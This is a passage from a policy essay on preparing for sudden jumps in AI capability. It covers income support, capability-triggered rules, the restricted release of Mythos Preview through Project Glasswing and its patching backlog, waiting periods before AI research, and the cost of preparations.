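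Data from 2026 give this view some support. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), the security researcher Patrick Garrity said that far more software flaws were reported in the first half of the year, but that the number attackers exploited wasn't growing. Finding a flaw is only one step in a profitable attack. However, less than three months of that period came after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, so we can't infer much about the longer-term effects.

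Slow adoption also protects some people better than others. A company may take years to reorganise its accounts department around AI, but a criminal group may adopt it sooner because it doesn't need compliance approval. Resilience works only for damage that people can repair, as when a hospital restores its records from a backup. It can't undo the release of a virus that has begun to spread.

Critics of reactive policy argue that a large enough jump leaves no time to respond. If one model is harmless and the next is dangerous, the first evidence of the danger may be the harm itself, and lawmakers take months or years to act. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

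This argument is sound against laws that a government would start drafting after a jump, but much weaker against backups and repair teams that already exist. Someone who accepts it should therefore want more resilience, and also some way to keep the most dangerous abilities from spreading before anyone has tested them. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree about resilience but are sceptical of trying to limit the spread. The disagreement is mostly about irreversible harm, since both sides have reason to pay for the same preparations against reversible harm.

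### Support for sudden job loss

According to Mertens and colleagues, governments still have time to build institutions that can respond to job losses from AI. Their finding that AI's ability to do office work improved gradually suggests that workers and policymakers will have several years of warning. But broad progress affects more kinds of work, so a scheme for a few threatened occupations could miss most of the people affected. Their data end before the fast progress of 2026, so governments shouldn't rely on having that much warning.

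Sarma and colleagues suggest linking economic support to observed effects, such as job losses and falling wages, rather than to forecasts of what AI will be able to do. The support system has to exist beforehand, because expanding unemployment insurance or making benefits portable between jobs can take years of legislation and administrative work. A government could pass the law now and have payments begin automatically when unemployment claims rise past a stated level.

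Income support suits uncertain jumps particularly well because most of its cost arises only if people lose their jobs. Paying 500,000 people $2,000 a month for a year would cost $12 billion. If the jump never comes, the government pays only to keep the system ready. Cash also helps a translator as much as a bookkeeper, so nobody has to guess which occupation will be hit.

Retraining is riskier because it requires a guess about which jobs will remain. If AI advances in many occupations at once, someone may spend a year learning a trade that AI can do by the time the course ends. Sarma and colleagues warn that after a sudden and widespread loss of jobs, comparable new work might not appear soon enough for retraining to help. Retraining makes more sense after a jump in a single field, when demand for other work is still strong.

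### Rules triggered by a capability

Governments and companies can also agree in advance on what to do when a model reaches a given level of ability. Sarma and colleagues argue that security rules should apply before a model's release, based on what it can do in tests, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is already a concern when it exists only inside a company. Evaluators therefore need access to unreleased models.

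Such a rule needs a safety margin, because ability keeps growing between one evaluation and the next, and during the response. Suppose evaluations are *e* months apart, the response takes *r* months, and a jump could put a model *j* months ahead of trend. If ability doubles every *d* months, the rule should take effect at the dangerous level divided by

2^((*e* + *r* + *j*)/*d*)

The table applies this to an illustrative dangerous level, a time horizon of 100 hours. It assumes a doubling time of 3.6 months and a response that takes three months. The seven-month jump is Epoch AI's central estimate of Mythos Preview's lead in cybersecurity.

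| Time between evaluations | Trigger with no jump | Trigger allowing for a seven-month jump |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 hours | 5 hours |
| 1 month | 46 hours | 12 hours |

Frequent evaluation allows a much higher trigger, but the trigger must still be low enough to allow for a jump. The best models already manage tasks that take people about a working week, so a trigger of 5 or 12 hours would restrict models that are still well short of the assumed danger. A trigger of 46 hours would avoid this, but a jump could carry a model past the dangerous level before the response was complete.

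Testing every new model before anyone uses it is better than testing on fixed dates, since jumps usually arrive with a new model. Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic reviewed for 24 hours before allowing wide use inside the company, to check that it wouldn't damage internal systems. Such a review can catch obvious problems, but a day is very little time to examine a model far more capable than its predecessors.

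Sarma and colleagues advise against rules that automatically trigger a policy response when AI crosses a set threshold. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy. The right threshold is hard to define in advance, and people dispute its importance once a model crosses it. A compromise would be to make a review automatic and leave the final response open. For example, a model that crosses the threshold could be restricted to vetted users for 30 days while a named official decides what to do next.

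Mythos Preview shows why companies need some discretion beyond their written rules. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of its cyber abilities, but said that its safety policy did not require this. The risk assessment under that policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

A company with discretion over its own rule can also weaken it. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and that critics cited the decision in a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. A company loses most by keeping a promise to pause when it is ahead of schedule and its rivals are still working, which is also when the promise matters most after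 a jump. Planners should therefore count a company's self-imposed rule as a protection only if someone outside the company can enforce it.

### What the restricted release of Mythos Preview achieved

Staged release means giving a new model to a small group first and widening access later. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join.

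Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws after the first month, and several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. By October, Anthropic claimed that at least 129,000 verified flaws had been found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many flaws were fixed, and it comes partly from a survey of partners.

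Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, and repairs were much slower. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, of which 97 had patches, according to dashboard text quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. The share with known patches had risen from 6% to 12%.

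At the average pace between those dates, about 100 patches a month, fixing the other 4,458 would take almost four years. Many of them may not need fixing, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an independent check, but false reports still take up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports. He had examined 34 of them by early November, and 19 of those were not security flaws.

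The number of repairs is also in dispute. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis by Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, who counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the number on Anthropic's dashboard. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 findings to the ledger, while only 15 were marked as fixed. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already objected in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders needed to check its claims. He also rejects the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

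The main obstacle was a shortage of people. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Candidate flaws also had to wait for someone to check them. In June VulnCheck estimated that working through the candidates Anthropic had not yet reported would take about 2.4 years. Companies that repaired their own code did far better, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a new Anthropic tool and the publicly available model Claude Opus 4.7.

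The head start was short, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within four weeks. Two and a half weeks after that, maintainers had patched only 97 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Safeguards on both companies' models probably gave defenders more time, because attackers could not freely use the models' full abilities, but that time helped mainly defenders who had staff ready to use it.

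Nobody knows how many attacks the restricted release prevented. The Hacker News reports another count by Garrity, who found that attackers had exploited only two of 300 flaws credited to Anthropic or Project Glasswing. Defenders may have fixed the important flaws in time, or most of the flaws may never have been attractive to attackers. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison with similar flaws that defenders did not know about, which attackers have no reason to disclose.

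A government that expects more jumps of this kind should pay for maintainers and reviewers before the next one. Such a fund would have been useful in 2025 whichever company built the first model of this kind. Paying for more scanning now would mostly add to the findings waiting to be reviewed and fixed.

Anthropic has since replaced all-or-nothing access with several levels. In a test on 50 cyber tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all of them for ordinary users. Safeguards blocked 46 for users approved for defensive work and none for those approved to simulate attacks. These levels let more defenders use the model without giving everyone its full abilities, but the approach depends on how well Anthropic checks who users are.

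### A waiting period for AI research

Restricting public access to a model doesn't stop its developer from using it privately to build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) set out principles for a law, including risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research.

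The length of the wait limits which tests can be done. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took 77 days, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and is also delaying the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. Fourteen days is long enough to run prepared tests, but not to investigate a surprising result in much depth.

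A waiting period would slow progress less than its supporters might hope. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

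A four-month delay would still help someone whose protection was nearly finished. In the hospital example, moving the whole forecast back four months would cut the chance of being caught during the two-year preparation from 17% to about 13%, which is worth roughly $0.7 billion. But a wait on internal research is best suited to jumps caused by feedback. It would not have prevented the jump in cybersecurity, because Anthropic attributed the advances behind Mythos Preview to human research.

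Some critics want a complete stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Claude might go through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Even six full waits of 14 days would total only 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

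Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology has great benefits. This disagreement depends on how long it takes to make advanced AI safe. If it takes several months, a series of waits could help substantially. If it takes ten years, waits of 60 or 90 days are useful mainly for detecting trouble, and the time needed for safety work has to come from something else.

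### The cost of preparing for jumps that never come

Good preparation will usually look like a waste of money. Suppose the hospital protection has to be renewed every two years, and the chance of needing it in each two-year period stays at 17%. On average, the ministry would then spend about $6 billion over 12 years for each time the protection was needed. Near the break-even probability of 5%, the average wait between uses would be about 40 years. A minister who cancelled the programme would therefore usually appear to have been right by the next election.

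Ten years without a jump isn't a good reason to stop preparing, either. Under the prior that assigns jumps a higher probability, the chance of crossing the threshold within two years stays above 5% until about 30 years have passed without one, and under the other prior the ministry would never have started. An agency should therefore publish the assumptions behind its decision, so that its successors can tell whether new evidence has changed them or people have lost patience.

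Defenses are much easier to justify when they also have everyday benefits. If the new hospital software also prevents $0.8 billion of damage from ordinary criminals, its net cost is $0.2 billion, and the break-even probability falls from 5% to 1%. Even someone who thinks dangerous jumps are rare might then buy it. This is a strong reason to begin with backups, faster patching and better testing, which recover much of their cost even if no jump occurs.

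Restrictions on AI often have the opposite effect. Sarma and colleagues point out that badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones, discourage open models and limit the tools available to defenders. These losses are hard to count because nobody can list the inventions that people never attempted. If a restriction cost $3 billion in lost benefits and prevented the same $20 billion loss, the break-even probability would be 15%. The jump model's 17% is only just above that, so a slightly lower jump rate would mean the restriction was not worth its cost.

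Restrictions therefore need better evidence than general preparations do, and a date on which they expire unless someone renews them. Irreversible harm is an exception, because the loss could be far larger than $20 billion and a government can't learn from a first mistake. A costly restriction may then be worth imposing even if the harm is unlikely, but its supporters should have to explain how the harm would happen and why the restriction would stop it, since otherwise the same argument could justify restricting almost anything.
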